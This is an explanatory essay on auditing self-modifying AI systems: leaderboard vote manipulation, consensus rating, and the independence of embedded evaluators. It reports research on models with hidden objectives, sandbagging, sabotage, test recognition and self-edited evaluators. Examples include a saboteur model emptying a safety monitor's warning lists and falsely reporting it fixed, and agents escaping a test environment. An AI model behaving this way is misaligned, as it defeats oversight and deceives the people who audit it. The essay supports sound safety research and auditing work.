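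Testing many versions and keeping the best, like best-of-n selection, rewards luck as well as quality. The researchers tested the effect of luck by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so luck could easily explain the 17-point gap. With that much error, the best of 27 identical versions would score about 21 points too high on average.

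The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena, the site's operator, replied that the researchers had arbitrarily picked the spread of abilities behind these figures. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived. It added that any developer could test several versions, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

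Arena is right that fresh votes remove the part of the advantage that comes from luck, but they leave the part that comes from picking the version that suits the site's voters. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model that Cohere had considered about equally good. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them. If the difference is real, new votes will preserve it. But the over-optimisation experiments described earlier give a reason to doubt that the higher-scoring version is better for anyone other than Arena's voters.

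Willison complained that Arena's first response did not address the main issue, that developers could quietly withdraw versions that scored badly. The operator has since tightened its rules. In a September 2025 policy, LMArena, as it was then called, said it would mark a score based on votes from before the model's release as preliminary until enough new votes arrived. However, it still reports the scores of unreleased versions only to their developers. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and set a public limit on private versions, for example three at a time.

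Publishing every score would matter even more for a self-modifying system. A developer that has raters score thousands of modified versions and reports only the highest-rated one has selected heavily for a high rating, and outsiders can't correct for this unless they know how many versions failed.

The party running a ranking also decides which models voters see. Singh and colleagues found that some models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34 percent of a day's contests on Arena, which ranks models by human votes. That was about ten times the highest rate for some smaller developers. Developers whose models appear more often also get more data to train on. When Singh and colleagues trained a small model on Arena conversations, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, while its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. Arena objected that the related test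 used an AI judge and 500 fixed questions, not its human voters. It says it shows strong models more often to give visitors a better experience, and according to its policy, the scoring corrects for this.

Retiring old models can also distort a ranking. The score assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A would beat C. This can fail when users' requests change after some models have been withdrawn. Singh and colleagues simulated four models under changing requests and found that withdrawing one halfway through changed the order of the rest. They also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. LMArena now keeps a public list. In a network where new versions replace old ones daily, the operator would have to keep some old versions running to make the scores comparable.

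### How few votes can change a rank

Outsiders can influence the ranking without the operator's help. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, calculated how many votes somebody would have to remove from several public datasets to change the top model:

| Dataset | Raters | Votes removed | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
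| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Public | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Public | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Public | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The two Chatbot Arena votes were unusual because a leading version of GPT-4 had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Huang and colleagues looked for the most influential votes, so the figures describe the worst case rather than a typical error. The figures are also weak evidence about quality, because the top two models were nearly tied. But in a network where the winner replaces every other version, two votes could decide what thousands of machines run, even when the top versions are nearly tied. MT-bench's rankings were more robust, perhaps because its 80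 questions were designed to separate good models from bad ones and experts rated the answers.

Adding false votes takes more effort than removing well-chosen votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that fewer than 1,000 votes would move a leading model up or down by one place. Moving the lowest-ranked model in the study up four places would take 381 votes, while the same rise for the model in fifth place would take 3,127. Models with few votes are easier to move, which is a problem for rating self-modifying systems because every new version starts with none.

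The attacker also has to go through many contests in which the target model does not appear, which leaves a trail that the operator could notice. Huang and colleagues list several proposed defences, including account checks, limits on voting speed, and software that looks for suspicious voting. They also cite evidence that an attacker can accurately tell which model wrote an answer, so hiding the models' names protects less than it appears to. A copy of the rated system might recognise its own answers in the same way.

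Rankings with more votes are also harder to manipulate. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that the manipulation needed to raise a model grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes. It describes attacks as feasible on rankings with around 100,000 votes, such as those for code and search. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so by the same rule an attack on it would take about 50 times as much manipulation. The paper also covers manipulation through the requests people submit and the models they nominate, which checks on voting alone would miss. One of its proposed defences is to group similar requests so that many requests of one kind cannot dominate the result.

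### Community Notes and agreement between camps

The social network X (formerly Twitter) built the rating system for its Community Notes feature to resist capture by one faction. Contributors can add a note with a short correction or explanation to a misleading post. Other contributors rate the note, and the public sees it only if it scores well enough. AI systems are now allowed to write notes too, but people do the rating. X publishes the scoring code and the data, so outsiders can recalculate the results.

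The system does not simply count votes. It predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

where $\mu$ is a baseline for all ratings, $i_u$ is the user's general tendency to approve of notes, $i_n$ is the note's quality, $f_u$ is the user's viewpoint and $f_n$ is the note's. Users don't declare a viewpoint. The program estimates all these numbers together from the pattern of past ratings, so two people who tend to like and dislike the same notes end up with similar values. If a note's support comes from one side, the last term accounts for it. Only approval that viewpoint and general leniency cannot explain adds to $i_n$, the number that decides whether the public sees the note.

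Suppose that 800 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 200 have −1, that nobody is especially lenient, and that the baseline is 0.4:

| | Approval in larger camp | Approval in smaller camp | Overall approval | Note quality $i_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.10 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.30 |

Note A would win an ordinary vote, but note B has three times the quality score. In this simple case, a note's quality is the midpoint between the two camps' approval rates, minus the baseline, so the size of each camp makes no difference. (X's program also pulls its estimates towards zero, which stops a note from scoring highly on a few ratings.)

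That makes the crudest attack nearly useless. If someone adds 800 fake accounts to the larger camp and they all approve note A, the note's overall approval rises from 74 to 86 percent, but its quality score rises only from 0.10 to 0.125.

False accounts in the smaller camp are far more effective. If 200 of them approve note A, that camp's approval rises to 55 percent and the note's quality rises to 0.325, which puts it ahead of note B. If they reject note B instead, its quality falls from 0.30 to 0.125. To be counted in the smaller camp, the accounts must first rate other notes as its members do. This takes time and may leave a pattern that researchers can find in the public data. But an attacker can use the public code to work out in advance what rating record the accounts need, and AI agents could build thousands of such records with little effort. Cross-viewpoint scoring makes each false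 account harder to prepare, but it still needs identity checks.

AI note-writers can also overload the rating process, because they can write notes far faster than people can rate them. If contributors supply 10,000 ratings a day for 500 notes, each note gets 20. If AI systems raise the number of notes to 5,000 and no new raters join, each gets two, and a few false accounts can decide the result. An operator can prevent this by limiting how many notes each AI system submits. It must also ensure that the AI systems writing notes don't control any of the accounts that rate them.

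An open network could score new versions of a self-modifying system in the same way, and approve only those that raters with different viewpoints support. This would protect a minority whom a new version treats badly, because the majority could not outvote them. It would not catch a fault that every camp overlooks, such as the skipped certificate check, which people may be equally unable to see whatever their politics. The program also finds whatever division best explains the ratings, which might be between people who like long answers and people who like short ones.

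Requiring agreement also makes approval easier to block than to obtain. This is usually safer for a change that might break a constraint, because delaying a good version by a week does less harm than letting a bad one spread. Security repairs are an exception, because a small group that wanted to keep a flaw open could vote against the repair. The network would then need another way to install it.

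## What can an outside audit establish about a changing system?

External auditors can question a system for days, look inside its model and compare one version with the next, rather than inferring its behaviour from users' scores. How much they learn depends on what the developer or the network lets them examine, and the system may later change itself in ways that make their findings out of date.

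Most of the evidence on how well audits work comes from auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden fault and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. When an ordinary audit finds nothing, nobody knows whether it missed a fault, but the organisers of a game know the fault is there and can count how often auditors miss it.

### Levels of access

| Access | What auditors can do | What they can test |
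|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send requests, read replies, write the opening words of a reply for the model to continue | Whether the system breaks a constraint in situations the auditors think of |
| Weights and internal activity | Record or alter the signals inside the network, retrain a copy | Whether the model holds information or abilities that its replies do not reveal |
| Training data | Search what the model learned from | Where a behaviour came from, and which others to look for |
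| Staff | Interview people, read internal documents | Whether anyone follows the written procedures |

Auditors of a self-modifying system would also need access to its scaffold, stored memory and record of past modifications, because any of these can contain a fault even when the weights haven't changed. The instruction to skip certificate checks was a fault of this kind. Access to staff could also help, because a log may list a change as approved when the approver never read it, but none of the experiments below tested such access.

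### A model with a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models and then trained it not to reveal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. Those three could test the model's behaviour, use tools for reading its internal activity, and analyse its training data. The team that failed did not have the training data, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) attributes the other teams' success largely to samples of it.

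Four teams are too few to show how much the data helped, especially since only one worked without it. A later test with AI agents also suggests that it helped. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools played the same game and won 13 percent of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Searching the training data and reading the model's internal activity were both key to winning. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so it acknowledges that the results may be unrepresentative.

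### AuditBench

AuditBench lets researchers compare auditing tools on many models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess its behaviour.

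The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any of the guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Helper model prompts the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
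| Helper model writes the openings of replies | 51.6% |
| Records of conversations by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The first three tools need no access to weights. They work because they take the model out of its role as an assistant, in which it has learned to conceal things. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When one of these tools had it write users' messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies.

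These averages combine very different results for different models. Across all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded 22.2 percent of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On that group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

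Five tools for looking inside the model raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group, but did slightly worse than chat alone on models with the stronger training against confession. Sometimes the agent missed evidence that a tool had revealed. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A tool showed activity related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have pursued this evidence, so the figures partly reflect the limits of the agent as well as those of the tools.

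### Hidden ability and open sabotage

Some constraints depend on what a system is able to do. A network might forbid any version that can help design a pathogen, for example, and test each version's knowledge of biology. A model could pass by performing below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The organisers, most of them from the UK government's AI Security Institute, prepared five models. Two performed badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They correctly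 identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest models.

The auditors then had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer brought out the sandbaggers' full ability, but it also improved some honest models, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training more for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Removing it may be enough for an auditor who wants to know the most a version can do. The researchers tested one team on a small number of models and offer no statistical guarantees.

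Audits do better when a model doesn't try to hide. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign ones. A researcher who audits Anthropic's real releases reviewed about 2,100 test conversations produced by Petri and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

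Without him, the automated audit would have flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but the program lost that evidence when it averaged scores and wrote its summary. In one conversation, a model that was asked to repair a safety monitor emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported the problem fixed. The benign models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the averages harder to interpret. Treutlein and colleagues say the averages would have exposed all three saboteurs if the benign models had behaved as well as the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. An audit of a constraint that must never fail should report the worst confirmed case as well as the average.

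### From planted faults to real ones

The auditors are cautious about applying these results to faults that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training like theirs changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. Faults that arise more diffusely may be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues think their results could overstate or understate the difficulty of auditing sandbagging that nobody planted. A model trained directly to sandbag does not have to reason about it, so auditors have no incriminating reasoning to read. But one extra training example may undo a password trick more easily than it would undo sandbagging that arose from a model's own goals.

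*Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites evidence that results can vary significantly with how researchers trained the target model, and says it is unclear whether a tool's advantage carries over to naturally occurring behaviour. According to *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), what an automated auditor elicits from a model can also depend on the background material the auditor receives.

A newer method has passed a small test on faults that arose naturally. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model briefly on blatant examples of the behaviour they suspect, while letting only a small share of its adjustable numbers change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more easily than one that does not. They measure this with the ratio

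$$R_p = \frac{e(M_p)}{e(M_{100\%})}$$

where $e$ is a score for how strongly the behaviour shows after training, $M_p$ is the model when a share $p$ of the numbers could change, and $M_{100\%}$ is the model when all of them could.

They tried it on Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code it has not run. Their ordinary test prompts showed no sign of this, although other researchers had used a large automated search to find prompts that trigger it. With 5 percent of the numbers free to change, the ratio was 0.64 for false claims about running code and zero for two behaviours the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

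The method suits a changing system because auditors can compare a new version with an older one. Kane and colleagues did something similar when they distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model, though they chose models whose hidden behaviour showed clearly. Auditors must still guess which behaviour to test for, though they don't need to know what triggers it. The method tests weights, so it would miss a fault in a scaffold. Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

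### When a model recognises the test

Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. If this can happen, a clean audit result is weaker evidence of good behaviour outside the test.

Suppose that 10 percent of versions are faulty, meaning they break a constraint, and that an audit catches 80 percent of those and never flags a version that complies. After a clean result, the chance that a version is faulty falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent. Now suppose that half of the faulty versions detect the audit and comply with the constraint while it runs. The audit then catches only 40 percent of faulty versions, and a clean result lowers the chance to about 6 percent.

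Auditors can make tests harder to recognise. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an AI judge pairs of transcripts, one from an audit by Petri and one from real use, and asked which was real. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the audit about half the time. It picked Petri's audit 4.6 percent of the time when Petri generated the setting itself, and 32.8 percent when Petri could use real instructions, tool definitions and codebases.

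These audits gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a programming task with an impossible test and told it not to alter the tests. Its rate of cheating did not change significantly as the audits became more realistic. This is mildly reassuring, but Kissane and colleagues call it a preliminary step. They suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it, and their audits were still far from realistic enough to make a model that certain.

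Audits of extreme situations are harder to disguise as real use. In a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown, audits almost never passed for real use, even with the real materials. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the share that passed to 15.0 percent, and adding the real materials raised it to 19.3 percent. Sonnet 4.5 also tended to mistake real but harmful conversations for tests. The constraints that matter most may therefore be the hardest to test without the model noticing.

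Repeated audits could make a self-modifying system more likely to keep a constraint only when it recognises a test. If only versions that pass survive, selection favours good behaviour during audits, whether or not a version keeps the constraint at other times, and this can happen without any version intending it. Auditors can reduce the problem by examining logs of ordinary work, which contain no test to recognise, although a rare violation may not appear in them.

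### How quickly a clean result expires

Even a correct audit describes only the version that the auditors examined. With an independent chance $p$ of a break at each modification, as in the earlier example of 1,000 modifications, the chance of at least one break after $n$ of them is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 0.1 percent, the risk grows like this:

| Modifications since the audit | Chance of at least one break |
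|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 51 | 5% |
| 80 | 8% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

A system that accepts 20 modifications a day would reach 80 in four days and 3,000 in five months. If the auditors take two weeks to write their report, the system will have changed 280 times by the time they finish, and the chance of a break will be 24 percent.

The 0.1 percent is an invented figure, and measuring the real rate would take a lot of work. An auditor who examines 3,000 modifications and finds no break can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent. That conclusion applies to later modifications only if the system keeps producing them in the same way.

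Modifications are also unlikely to be independent, since they come from the same procedure and build on one another. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the procedure has a fault, in which case 1 percent of its modifications break the constraint, and that without the fault none do. The average risk per modification is still 0.1 percent. But the chance of any break after 3,000 modifications is now about 10 percent instead of 95 percent, and if the procedure is faulty, the auditors should expect about 30 breaks. Finding the fault in the procedure would then do far more good than finding a single bad version.

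Dependence between modifications can also make matters worse. An early modification may make later breaks more likely, for instance by weakening a test. Safety may also decline gradually, as it did in the models that Shao and colleagues measured every 10 training steps, so that no single modification counts as the break. Later versions may also inherit a break, as they inherited the certificate instruction.

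Auditing each modification reduces the risk if the system has to wait for the result. If the check catches 90 percent of breaks, the chance that at least one gets through in 3,000 modifications falls from 95 to 26 percent. If it catches only 22 percent, the average success rate on AuditBench's hardest group, the chance is still about 90 percent. These figures again assume independent errors, but a check that cannot detect a certain kind of fault will miss it every time. False alarms also add work. A check that wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless modifications would produce about 150 false alarms in 3,000 modifications, compared with about three real breaks.

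Running a full audit only after certain changes would take less work. Pu and colleagues call for reassessing the evaluations and safeguards whenever the improvement mechanism changes, because those checks apply to every later update. The auditors would have to decide which changes qualify by examining the changes themselves, rather than relying on the system's descriptions of them. When the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent removed the markers, it described the edit in a comment as a change of format.

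Continuous auditing of a system already in use can detect problems promptly but not prevent them, so it is enough only when the harm is reversible. Auditors also need fresh tests, because a developer could otherwise keep modifying the system until it passed the old ones, and a pass would be weaker evidence after each attempt.

### Auditing the process of improvement

Findings about the improvement procedure could stay useful for longer than findings about one version, because they apply to modifications the system has not made yet. Researchers who publish self-improving systems provide much less evidence of this kind. Chen and colleagues, whose definition of an audit came up in connection with GPT-4o, distinguish claims about the product, meaning the final system, from claims about the process that made it. They recorded what evidence each of 90 studies reports:

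| Evidence reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the tasks used in development | 81 of 90 |
| Evaluation on tasks that played no part in selection | 54 of 90 |
| Audited scores at several points in a run | 39 of 90 |
| Comparison with a method that had the same resources | 33 of 90 |
| At least two full runs with audited results | 20 of 90 |
| Earlier and later procedures compared from the same start with the same resources | 4 of the 26 claiming a better procedure |

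The true figures are probably somewhat worse. An AI assistant first classified the studies, and it erred more often than the person who checked a random sample. In that sample, 45 percent of the self-improvement studies used tasks that had played no part in selection, and 14 percent audited two or more runs. These figures cover only what researchers reported, and some researchers may have done more.

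When only the final product is reported, a useless process can look productive. Chen and colleagues consider a loop that tries 99 modifications, none of which makes any difference, and accepts each one that beats the best score so far on a noisy test. On average, it will accept about four. If the noise is independent and follows a bell curve, the reported score will rise by about 2.5 times the size of a typical error. An auditor who sees only the accepted modifications and the rising score can't tell this loop from one that makes real improvements.

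A claim that the improvement procedure itself has got better needs a different test. Over a normal run, the procedure and the system it works on change together, so a large late gain may mean only that the system had become easier to improve. Chen and colleagues recommend giving an earlier and a later version of the procedure identical copies of the system and the same resources. In MetaRSI, one of the few projects to do this, the updated procedure added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. In another project, AIDE², the two procedures finished at 0.780 and 0.782, and the developers reported the result as inconclusive.

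The same test could measure how well a procedure preserves constraints. Auditors would give both procedures a system that satisfies the constraint, let each make several hundred modifications, and count how many of the resulting versions still satisfy it. Chen and colleagues studied claims of improvement, so their figures do not show how many researchers have tried this.

Their reporting standard also gives a good idea of what an audit of the process should record:

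- every candidate modification, including the rejected ones, with its cost and the reason for the decision;
- development and audit scores for the same versions, at points fixed in advance;
- the results of all full runs, not just the best one;
- every change to a test or evaluator, who authorised it, and the scores before and after on a fixed set of examples;
- every repair that people made by hand.

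To audit a constraint, the record should also include the result of each check on each version. Changes to evaluators deserve particular attention. In 14 of the 90 studies, the system changed its own evaluator, scoring rules or tests, and eight of those studies reported no fixed outside reference for the changes. Human repairs also matter because they can make a system look more self-sufficient than it is. In the robotics project whose robot never managed its target task, people made about two repairs to the surrounding program for every skill change the system accepted.

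The record must be kept where the system cannot edit it, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive was. Pu and colleagues warn that a system that can change its auditing or rollback procedures could make later oversight less effective.

Repeated runs are the expensive part of an audit. One Darwin Gödel Machine run cost $22,000, so ten would cost $220,000 at that price. An open network in daily use has only one history, so auditors would have to copy the system at some point and let the copies develop separately in a sandbox. If the constraint held in all ten runs, the auditors could say with 95 percent confidence only that the true failure rate was below about 26 percent per run.

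## Are the auditors independent, and can they stop anything?

Outside auditors examine the leading AI companies by agreement. The company decides what they see and for how long, and it sometimes pays them. This arrangement gives auditors a reason to soften their findings, and even a blunt finding may change nothing if the company is free to carry on. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outsiders much more access. Their agreements since then give some idea of how independent such auditors can be.

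### The promises of September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how people might lose control of AI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers started with two days on site and ended up with six. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

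On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same and give them "employee-like access". Such people are usually called embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about building and releasing it, and talk directly to staff. They can therefore check whether a company keeps its own safety commitments, which nobody can learn by testing a finished model. They would also be present while a system changes, instead of having to reconstruct the changes afterwards.

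Later that month, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports.

These promises left the practical terms open. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund the evaluators.

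### Accenture and METR at Anthropic

On 18 September Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes trying to make models misbehave and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, but Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

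Accenture and Anthropic already did business together. They have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The partnership promotes Anthropic's tools to large firms, so Accenture earns money when the products it evaluates succeed. NPR found that neither company addressed the potential conflict in its press release.

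More than 100 AI researchers, among them Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on the day of the announcement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists the letter's minimum conditions for an independent evaluator:

- no frontier AI company owns or governs it;
- it has no other significant commercial business with such companies;
- it accepts no payment or reward that depends on what it finds.

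Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. The letter rules out payment by the company only if it depends on the findings, but a fixed fee can still influence an evaluator who hopes for another contract. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who works on AI auditing, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes her and reports that more than 200 researchers and evaluators have called for evaluators to keep full editorial control over their reports.

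METR comes closer to the letter's conditions. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their executives, but it has disclosed that free use of the companies' products and access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with employees of those companies. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

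An auditor that isn't paid by a company may still let the company edit its report. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary. METR approved the final wording and disclosed the arrangement. Letting a company correct errors and remove secrets is reasonable, but readers can't tell from the final text whether an edit also softened a conclusion.

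Some evidence suggests that METR can publish findings with consequences. In November it reported on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development. The report raised concerns about how close companies were to having AI build more powerful models by itself, and led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

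### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The three, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, had all worked on safety, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

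Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

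Balesni similarly wrote that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. Wang warned that colleagues who worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next.

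OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In a 9 October statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said that an investigation had found clear policy violations and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers described in their open letter. They also said OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them.

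OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three fired safety researchers mishandled, and it said it did not think a public exchange would help. The Wall Street Journal's sources, quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. From what both sides have published, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI punished legitimate cooperation or a real leak.

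The effect on future audits may be much the same whichever account of the dismissals is true. An employee who knows that a version skipped a safety check now has to wonder whether they could be fired for telling an evaluator. Clear written rules on what staff may share would help honest employees in either case.

### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Contrary to Balesni's fear, OpenAI did not cut METR off, but METR's task is narrower than the one it had proposed.

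| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether monitoring would reveal it | OpenAI can withhold information and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Covers one training run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
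| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

The Apollo agreement is the most informative about publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will publish two reports. thezvi sets out the conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

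A stricter rule covers what employees say. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team turned off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from a log. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumours, but it also lets OpenAI block a true account when there is no other evidence for it.

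OpenAI also approves in advance which employees assessors may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about OpenAI would therefore have to make it with the company's knowledge. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

Several safety researchers say this is not the access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. The three dismissed researchers also see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its head of frontier assurances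 said the assessors would have access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The critics are right about the pledge, but the agreements still give outsiders much they would not otherwise have. Assessors can study training checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different stages of its training, to see when a bad behaviour first appeared. METR can also choose its own priorities within the run it examines. The larger gap is that, as thezvi notes, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

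### What happens when the audited party pays

Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest. They tell investors how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and the sellers of the bonds usually pay for the ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers could in effect shop around for the rating they wanted. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that AI auditing risks repeating this mistake.

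Hiring more evaluators can make things worse if the developer controls which results are published. Suppose that a system has a fault and that each evaluator has an 80 percent chance of finding it, independently of the others. A developer that hires one evaluator has a 20 percent chance of getting a clean report. If it hires five and can choose which report to publish, its chance of having a clean one rises to 67 percent. If all five reports must be published, the chance that every one is clean is only 0.03 percent. Real evaluators use similar methods and will often miss the same faults, so the 0.03 percent figure is too optimistic.

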